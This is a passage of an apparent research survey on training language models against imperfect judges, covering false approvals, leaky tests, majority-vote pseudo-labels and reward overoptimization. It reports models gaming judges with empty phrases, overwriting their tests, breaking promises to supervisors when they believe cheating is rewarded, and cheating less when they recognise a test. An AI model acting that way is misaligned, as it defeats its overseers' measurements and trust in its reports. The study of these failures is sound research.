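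When a perfect judge replaced the faulty one at one step in ten, most models that would have plateaued improved later instead. Preventing a collapse took a perfect judge at every second step. Even then, most of the models kept using the trigger and combined it with correct working. The faulty judge approved everything they wrote, so they learned nothing more from it and improved only through the steps with the perfect judge.

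### Code tests that let wrong programs through

Planted errors may be unusually easy to learn because a single trigger works on every question. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass all of them. An extended version has about 105 per task.

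Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with two different rewards, one based on the original tests and the other on only the extra tests. Everything else was identical, including the 250 training tasks. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps, and had registered the main comparison in advance, including the size of gap that would count as harmful.

The weaker tests raised training reward by 8.37 points but made the model neither noticeably better nor worse. On 292 tasks kept out of training, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval of −0.42 to 0.74 that was well inside the preregistered limit of 1.5.

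Some of the apparent false approvals weren't real errors, because the extra tests also contain mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and judged about 48% of them to be definitely wrong. The share was 69% in an earlier version of the audit, before Zhang excluded more cases in which the tests were at fault.

Training didn't make the false approvals more common. They accounted for 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase, although the test for one was too weak to rule out a modest rise. The untrained models were already making most of the same mistakes. Sixteen programs sampled per task before training predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false approvals.

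The reward may explain why the model didn't drift towards wrong programs. A right program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same point, so the algorithm favours neither. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were wrong, and the algorithm did reinforce mistakes. But each weakness in the tests is specific to one task. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless on the next, whereas the triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiment worked everywhere. Even within one of the worst tasks, all 55 definitely wrong programs were different.

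Zhang claims this result only for small models, short tasks and fairly brief training. A stronger model might notice a flaw that many weak tests share, such as a failure to check unusual inputs. The result suggests that scattered errors in a label corrector's judge mainly inflate the training score, at least while the corrector can't find a pattern in them.

### When the judge is a language model

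Programs that check answers against fixed rules mostly make false rejections, because a right answer can take a form that the rules don't allow for. Language models used as judges mostly make false approvals. Gupta and Joshi give figures from Cai and colleagues for one set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and approved no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and approved 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

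In tests by Huang and colleagues that the survey covers, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers in general science, where right answers take more forms. Huang and colleagues also found that model-based checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit, and that policies trained with them could end up worse. In one run, the reward from a fine-tuned judge that writes out its reasoning diverged from the true reward near step 450. A judge that only outputs a score was not exploited in the same way.

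Some responses can get false approvals from a language model judge on almost any question. Zhao and colleagues found that some judges often approve a response consisting of a generic opening phrase and no answer. When they trained a policy against such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into outputs with no content. The policies found these outputs without being shown them. Retraining the judge on such outputs reduced the problem, though other inputs could still trigger false approvals.

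Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, have also failed when policies trained on their scores. Agrawal and colleagues used one to reward whole solutions while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Tiwari and colleagues found that 43% of the reward a policy had gained from such a model disappeared when they rephrased the policy's solutions. Rephrasing doesn't change the reasoning, so much of the gain must have come from wording that the reward model scored highly. One of the exploited reward models had held up well against direct attempts to fool it, so passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to train on.

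Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to fool on open-ended tasks, where answers can't be checked against a key. They measured success with a separate, stronger model, the gold judge. Policies trained against judges that don't reason exploited them at every size, earning high scores from the training judge but not from the gold judge. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with both. But according to Gupta and Joshi, these policies' outputs had fooled the gold judge too, and they won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a benchmark scored by a language model.

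That result makes some apparent successes hard to interpret. If a model supplies the "true" reward in an experiment, a policy can exploit both that model and the training reward model, and the researchers will see no gap between the two scores. The arithmetic and code experiments are easier to trust because programs checked the answers, although Zhang still had to correct for faulty tests.

Policies also exploit some errors sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave judges eight biases, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit, perhaps because fewer ordinary answers happened to trigger them. Khalifa and colleagues let policies overwrite the tests that scored their programs, and only two of the eight policies learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

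Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the harm from a judge's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Exploitable false approvals lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Errors tied to particular questions, including wrong gold labels that match the agent's own mistakes, lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues' study alone, and Gupta and Joshi applied it to the others afterwards.

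### From a learned trigger to reward-seeking

In most of these experiments, a policy produced a trigger by chance and training reinforced it. A more capable model might instead reason about what the judge is likely to approve and produce that. How often the trigger appears at the start of training would then matter less.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents whatever scores it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes will score well. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can hack by habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without representing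 how its reward works. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that pursues the task from one that pursues the reward, because a good judge rewards doing the task. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the judge. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy's documents described a judge that rewards finishing tasks at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents described both preferences because a model that learns only what the judge rewards may assume that its users and developers want the same thing.

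The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. Each model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Judge rewards finishing the task | Judge rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
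| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it had seen any of the documents. Believing that the judge rewards honesty changed its behavior much more, making it keep its word most of the time. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well, much more than earlier in training. In tests of harmless coding-style choices, the later versions also sided with the judge more often, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

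Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. When Højmark and colleagues reversed the judge's supposed preference on a point of coding style, the ordinary model's behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. A second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which matched Redwood's impression that its tendency to cheat was weaker. Cheating therefore sometimes, but not always, accompanies a broader tendency to pursue reward.

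These measurements apply only to the tasks the researchers tested, and the models may not have fully believed the documents. They are still a concern for anyone training a label corrector from a capable language model. If the model has learned to work out what its judge rewards, it may look for the faded scans from the start.

### How often leading models cheat

Several groups have measured whether trained models exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The tests don't train the models, so any cheating comes from behavior they had already learned. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every leading model it tested exploited such flaws on some tasks, and that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised the rate substantially. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found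 exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

In one recent test, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. The test covered 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

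Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on another set of trap tasks and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan had found that the two cheated about equally often. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the evaluator METR saw an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of tasks.

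A model may also cheat less because it recognises a test. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice added a line to one trap task saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can sometimes recognise a test without such a line, its low scores elsewhere may understate how often it would cheat in ordinary use.

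Models that cheat may also be dishonest in other ways. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* compared many models and found that the ones that cheated more on agent tasks also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The post calls this weak evidence of a general tendency. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

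## What happens when the agent and the labeller make the same mistakes?

A corrector that shares the labeller's mistake does not change the wrong label, so the judge has no change to reject. Exploiting the judge, by contrast, leaves evidence, because the corrector has to change labels to earn the reward.

Suppose the labeller, the corrector and the judge in the running example all learned from an archive that listed every fax as a letter, and that this explains 40 of the 100 wrong labels. The corrector fixes the other 60 and the judge approves all 60 changes. The judge is right about everything it reviews, but the 40 faxes are still labelled as letters. If the corrector happened to label a fax correctly, the judge would reject the change, and a penalty for rejections would train the corrector not to relabel faxes. A person who checked only the items on which the models disagreed would miss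 all 40 errors.

The agent's and labeller's mistakes overlap completely when one model supplies both the answers and the labels used to reward them. Several research groups have trained language models this way, so there is good evidence about what happens.

### Training on the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on test questions without using the answer key. The model attempts each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, as with R-Zero's solver. An attempt earns one point if it matches the pseudo-label and zero otherwise. The algorithm trains on 32 of the attempts. When the question comes up again, the updated model makes new attempts, and their most common answer becomes the new pseudo-label.

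Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved surprisingly well, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, which was close to the result of training on the real answers. Some of this gain may come from recall. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B could do so only 3.8% of the time, but a version of it still rose from 48.6% to 63.7% in Zuo and colleagues' tests.

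### How wrong labels can give right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority-vote labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. This is because a wrong answer correctly gets no reward whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit".

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the model makes twelve attempts. Two give 7, one gives 12, and the other nine each give a different wrong answer. The pseudo-label is 7, the most common answer. Both attempts that gave 7 are wrongly rewarded, and the one that gave 12 wrongly gets nothing. The other nine correctly get nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

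When the label is wrong, the attempts that get wrong rewards are those that match the label and those that are right. If 8% of all rewards on AIME were wrong, and all of them came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, these two groups made up about 13% of the attempts on those questions (0.08/0.63). That fits Zuo and colleagues' finding that the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of the model's outputs.

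Despite the 92% figure, training pushes the model towards 7, which is wrong. In the example, both points go to wrong answers, and the right answer gets no more than the scattered mistakes do, so Youden's index for the question is below zero. The zeros correctly given to wrong answers only discourage answers that the model seldom gave.

These correct rewards also become rarer as training goes on. Once eleven of the twelve attempts give 7 and the other gives a different wrong answer, only one reward in twelve is right, while the average reward has risen from 2/12 to 11/12. When all twelve give 7, they all earn the same reward, so the algorithm has no differences to learn from. The model then keeps giving 7 unless training on other questions changes its answer. If the attempts agreed like this on every question, reward accuracy would fall to the accuracy of the labels, which on AIME was 37%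 at the start.

### Does the model only become surer of what it already believed?

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the dynamics for a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and β the weight on the usual KL penalty. If training ran to its optimum against a fixed pseudo-label, the new probability would be

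p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β at 1, a majority answer that starts at 20% would rise to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% over four such rounds, though real updates move only part of that distance each time. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular but unverified wrong answer earns reward and so gains a larger share of the next vote. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and each update raises its share, the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start.

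In one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, average accuracy finished more than 20 points above that of the first majority vote. A model that only learned to repeat its first majority answers would have finished level with that vote, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions.

The likely reason is that a model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one changes its answers to others. He and colleagues tested a related reward, based on the model's confidence instead of a vote, by training a small model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its first answer, whether right or wrong. They then trained it separately on six problems where the highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong, and its answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. Training on other questions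 therefore sometimes removes a shared mistake that is hard to remove by training on the question where it occurs.

### Gains on small sets, collapse on large ones

Whether that help from other questions lasts seems to depend on the amount of training data. With about 17,000 problems, He and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model at first matched or beat a copy trained on gold labels, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one of these runs dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Tuning the training settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

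The model stayed stable for all 600 steps of the test with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, every 512-problem run collapsed and no 32-problem run did. He and colleagues suspect that a model can memorise a few problems without changing its general way of answering. The KL divergence from the starting model supports this, since it reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

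Another experiment used 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, and the model's answers agreed with one another more and more. Its scores on two outside tests still improved, so the run was useful for building a better model, but it failed completely as a way to correct the 32 labels.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the wrong labels cause the collapse. Pseudo-label accuracy kept falling before performance did. When the researchers used gold answers to exclude every question with a wrong pseudo-label, performance stayed stable.

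Average accuracy can also hide a model's losses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lin and colleagues of three models trained on majority votes. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose. Researchers still can't say in advance which labels to trust, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes the lack of a formal framework for when such labels are reliable.

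### Fixed labels that repeat the model's mistakes

In majority voting, the labels change along with the model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied fixed labels that came from the model's own errors, which is closer to the case of a corrector trained on a labeller's output.

Zhu and Kang's dataset came from Rulin Shao and colleagues, who had collected wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used them as labels to train the same model. The model had seemed to learn almost as well from these as from correct labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program hadn't recognised the key's answer when it was written in another form.

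They therefore had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, checked the labels against these lists with a program and then a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. They found no judge errors in the last sample of 100. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose labels really were wrong.

Trained only on these wrong labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Across all the tests, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and no level of noise was harmless.

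The training reward, however, was 149% higher on average with the wrong labels than with the right ones, because the model already tended to produce those wrong answers. A designer who compared the two runs by reward alone would have picked the one trained with the wrong labels.

### Why correcting for the error rate fails

If errors are random and their rate is known, an algorithm can adjust its updates to compensate. Zhu and Kang tested one such correction, from Cai and colleagues, using the true error rates, along with four other variants of the learning algorithm. With half of the labels wrong, none of the five beat the basic algorithm by more than two points on every test, and all of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

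The correction fails because it treats all questions alike. When errors are random, right answers to every question still earn more on average than wrong ones, so the correction can restore the weakened signal. But if a question's label is always 7 and the right answer is 12, then 7 earns the point every time and 12 never does. Even if the algorithm knows that half of all labels are wrong, it can't tell that this is one of them.

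Human errors also lowered performance. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals. The five models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, so the errors affected large models too.

### Why other studies found noise harmless

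These results seem to contradict those of Lv and colleagues, whose model learned well with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the type of error. Lv and colleagues' reversals were unrelated to the answers the model tended to give, while Zhu and Kang's labels repeated their model's own mistakes.

The two studies also use different standards for success. On MATH-500, Lv and colleagues' model lost about four points, and Zhu and Kang's lost about three with half of its labels wrong. The losses are similar, although the base models differ. Lv and colleagues count their result as tolerance because their model had started so low, while Zhu and Kang count theirs as damage because clean labels would have done better.

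Other kinds of error can do more damage than shared ones. When Lv and colleagues reversed half of the rewards, their model learned nothing. Reversing the reward for a question rewards every wrong answer to it, whereas a wrong label rewards only one. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as labels, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started, perhaps because only lucky guesses were rewarded. Shared errors differ from other errors in that the reward looks healthy and knowing the error rate doesn't help.

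### Letting the model correct its labels

Since the error rate isn't enough, a method has to work out which labels are wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, from April 2026, does this using the policy's own answers. It first separates wrong labels into two types. An *inactive* label is a wrong answer that the policy never gives, so every attempt earns zero and the question is wasted but does no harm. An *active* label is a wrong answer that the policy sometimes gives, so training reinforces it.

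The paper's method, Online Label Refinement, relies on a pattern in early training. Even with half of the labels wrong, the model's majority answers at first improve about as fast on the mislabelled questions as on the others, because what it learns from good labels carries over. Later the mislabelled questions fall behind. The method therefore trains normally for a few passes through the data and then replaces a label with the majority answer if two conditions hold:

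- The share of attempts giving the majority answer has been rising from pass to pass.
- The current majority answer is also the one that has led most often so far.

The experiments used a four-billion-parameter model and 800 problems. Inactive noise consisted of strings that the model was unlikely to write, and active noise consisted of wrong answers that it had just given. The figures are average percentage scores on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model averaged 24.8.

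| Share of wrong labels | Inactive, no refinement | Inactive, refined | Active, no refinement | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Refinement helped in every row. With half of the labels wrong and active, more than 90% of the majority answers it selected were right, and dropping either condition made the selection about 20 points less accurate. But at 90% active noise, the refined model barely beat the untrained one, and it did worse than a model that ignored the labels and trained on majority votes, which scored 36.9.

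The theory behind the method assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, which isn't true when the agent and the labeller share an error. Suppose the label for a question is 7, the right answer is 12, and the model answers 7 in half of its attempts and 12 in a fifth. Training makes 7, already the most common answer, even more common, so 7 meets both conditions and the "refined" label is still 7. The experiments don't test this case separately, because the active labels could be any wrong answer the model had given, not just its most frequent one.

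The method is safer if the label is 12, because training then rewards 12 and the share of 7 should fall. The first condition then fails, so the correct label is kept. The label would be lost only if training on other questions pushed the model towards 7 strongly enough to outweigh the reward for 12.

### Buying the labels that matter most

The remaining option is to get gold labels for some of the questions. Wang and colleagues asked which questions to choose when the labelling budget covers 20% of them. They measured the value of a gold label by how much it would change the training signal, which they computed as the distance ‖A − Ã‖. Here A is the list of advantages that the attempts would get under the gold label, and Ã is the list under the pseudo-label. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's spread.

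For the twelve attempts in the earlier example, the distance is about 5.2. If the attempt that gave 12 had also been wrong, the distance would be 3.5, since a gold label that no attempt matches gives every attempt the same score and so provides no training signal. The measure therefore gives more weight to questions that the model sometimes gets right but is learning to get wrong. That makes sense for improving the model, but it gives less weight to mistakes the model always makes, which a label corrector has no other way of finding.

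Computing the distance requires the gold label, so Wang and colleagues' system, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it from features such as the length of the attempts and the spread of the answers. The first picks out questions whose pseudo-labels look reliable, and CARE trains on those pseudo-labels unchanged. The second ranks the remaining questions by predicted value. CARE buys labels for the highest-ranked questions and drops the others from training.

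These are average percentage scores on six mathematics tests for three model sizes. In the second and third rows, questions without a gold label kept their majority label.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% gold, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% gold, chosen by the true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% gold | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
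| All gold | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Buying labels at random did not prevent collapse and was barely better than buying none. CARE stayed stable and, with the largest model, came within a point of training entirely on gold labels.

Better targeting can't be the only reason CARE did better, because it beat even the version that chose which labels to buy by the true distance. That version kept training on all its other majority labels, including the wrong ones, while CARE discarded the doubtful ones. The rival methods generally did better when Wang and colleagues trained them on the purchased labels alone. Choosing well still mattered, since CARE did worse when it bought labels at random from the questions it had flagged as unreliable.

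### Do different judges make different mistakes?

A cheaper option is to replace the single judge with several different models, in the hope that one will catch errors another misses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent such judges are. Nine language models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people.

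If k judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. More judges of the same sort would hardly help, since the formula can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of these, giving the same wrong label on the other 29. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli calculates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they could use the right answers. Some of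 the disagreement may not be error, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, where it was right about 93% of the time.

Kohli's judges only scored a fixed set of items, but Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against a panel of judges. They gave a four-billion-parameter model school-level word problems and asked a judge whether each solution was correct. The reward was based on the probability the judge gave to "Yes". When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with gold labels. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be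 right.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the four judges marked as correct. Showing the judge the correct answer on 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and doing so on 1% prevented most of the decline.

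## How much optimisation is too much?

Rentschler and Roberts would have kept nearly all of the gain if they had stopped training before their model's accuracy collapsed. But a designer without gold labels sees only the proxy reward, which keeps rising, and so needs another way to decide when to stop.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the current policy π and the starting policy π₀. For one input it is

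KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

summed over the possible outputs y. The usual figure is an average over inputs, and its unit is the nat. Suppose a policy drops everything except a group of outputs that it used to produce with probability q, and keeps that group's proportions. The divergence is then ln(1/q), so narrowing down to a tenth of the old outputs costs 2.3 nats and narrowing down to a thousandth costs 6.9. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, costs ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

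A KL budget limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Take the corrector whose judge approves any wrong change to 45 faded scans. Suppose the starting policy makes the right change to each of the 100 wrong labels 10% of the time, and a wrong change to each faded scan 10% of the time. Raising any one of these probabilities to 100% adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of KL divergence for that item. Averaged over the 1,000 items, the 100 right changes add 0.23 nats and the 45 wrong ones add 0.10. A budget large enough for all the right changes is therefore more than twice what all the wrong ones require.

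### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), three OpenAI researchers measured how a language model's performance changes as it is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

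With d standing for √KL, two formulas fitted the average gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The formulas also show how far optimisation can go past the peak before the whole gain is lost. Under best-of-n sampling, this happens at four times the KL of the peak, and under reinforcement learning at e², or about 7.4, times. But reinforcement learning also used far more KL to achieve the same gain, so a safe KL budget for one method can't be used to set the budget for the other.

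One test question was a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 100 described a tornado and got 0.90 and −0.34. Single questions don't always follow the average curve, though. The top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, and it scored 0.55 with the gold model, higher than the sponge. If the proxies share some of the gold model's mistakes, the real decline starts earlier than the curves suggest.

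Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α under reinforcement learning hardly changed, so a larger proxy mostly postponed the decline. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies were little better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since the gold scores of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

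In these tests, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but left its gold score unchanged, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The same curve appears with direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

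### How large a budget the labels can support

The 2022 formulas describe a curve after the fact, and they have no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. A designer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a budget of K nats. The average gain in true reward over the starting policy, Δ, then satisfies

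Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof sets two separate upper bounds. The first comes from the limit on KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its average reward is the mean of the reward distribution. Shifting a normal distribution up by Δ takes Δ²/(2σ²) nats, the least that can raise its mean by that much, so K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K).

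The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for the prompt in hand. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only the mean from those. The best it can do is to pick the top one of the 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. (The 1 in the formula covers the option of settling for the mean.)

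With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, 2pM is 600 and ln(1 + 2pM) is about 6.4. Increasing the optimisation budget beyond 6.4 nats, roughly what best-of-1,600 sampling uses, therefore can't raise the ceiling above 3.6σ.

That figure is an upper limit, not a target. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of a similar bound, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. Here p√(2M) is 0.77, and raising it to 4 would take eight million comparisons. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset.

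The bound also levels off where the 2022 curves fall. In the proof, the judge scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, and a larger budget never lowers the expected true reward of a policy that maximises such a score. The curves can therefore fall only if the judge is overconfident about some outputs, as real reward models often are.

Adding more labels raises the ceiling slowly. Doubling the 300,000 comparisons adds 0.7 nats to the useful budget and raises the ceiling by 5%, while collecting ten times as many raises it by 17%. Doubling the ceiling would take about 65 trillion comparisons in total. Since the formula contains only the product pM, making the comparisons twice as relevant to the prompts helps as much as doubling their number. For a label corrector, it is therefore better to collect labels on the kinds of item it will handle.

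To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. For the largest proxy, it explained 97.2%. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, it still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

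These results are strong evidence for diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. The constants a and b were free parameters, so the fits don't confirm the 6.4 nats. All the policies came from best-of-n sampling or reweighting fixed samples, not from reinforcement learning.

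### When a KL penalty fails

That bound depends heavily on the normal distribution, which makes very large values extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the judge's error, and shows that what a KL penalty can do depends on the tail of X.

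Theorem 1 of the paper states that if a starting distribution Q is heavy-tailed, then for any target B and any ε > 0 there is a distribution P with

mean of P > B and KL(P, Q) < ε.

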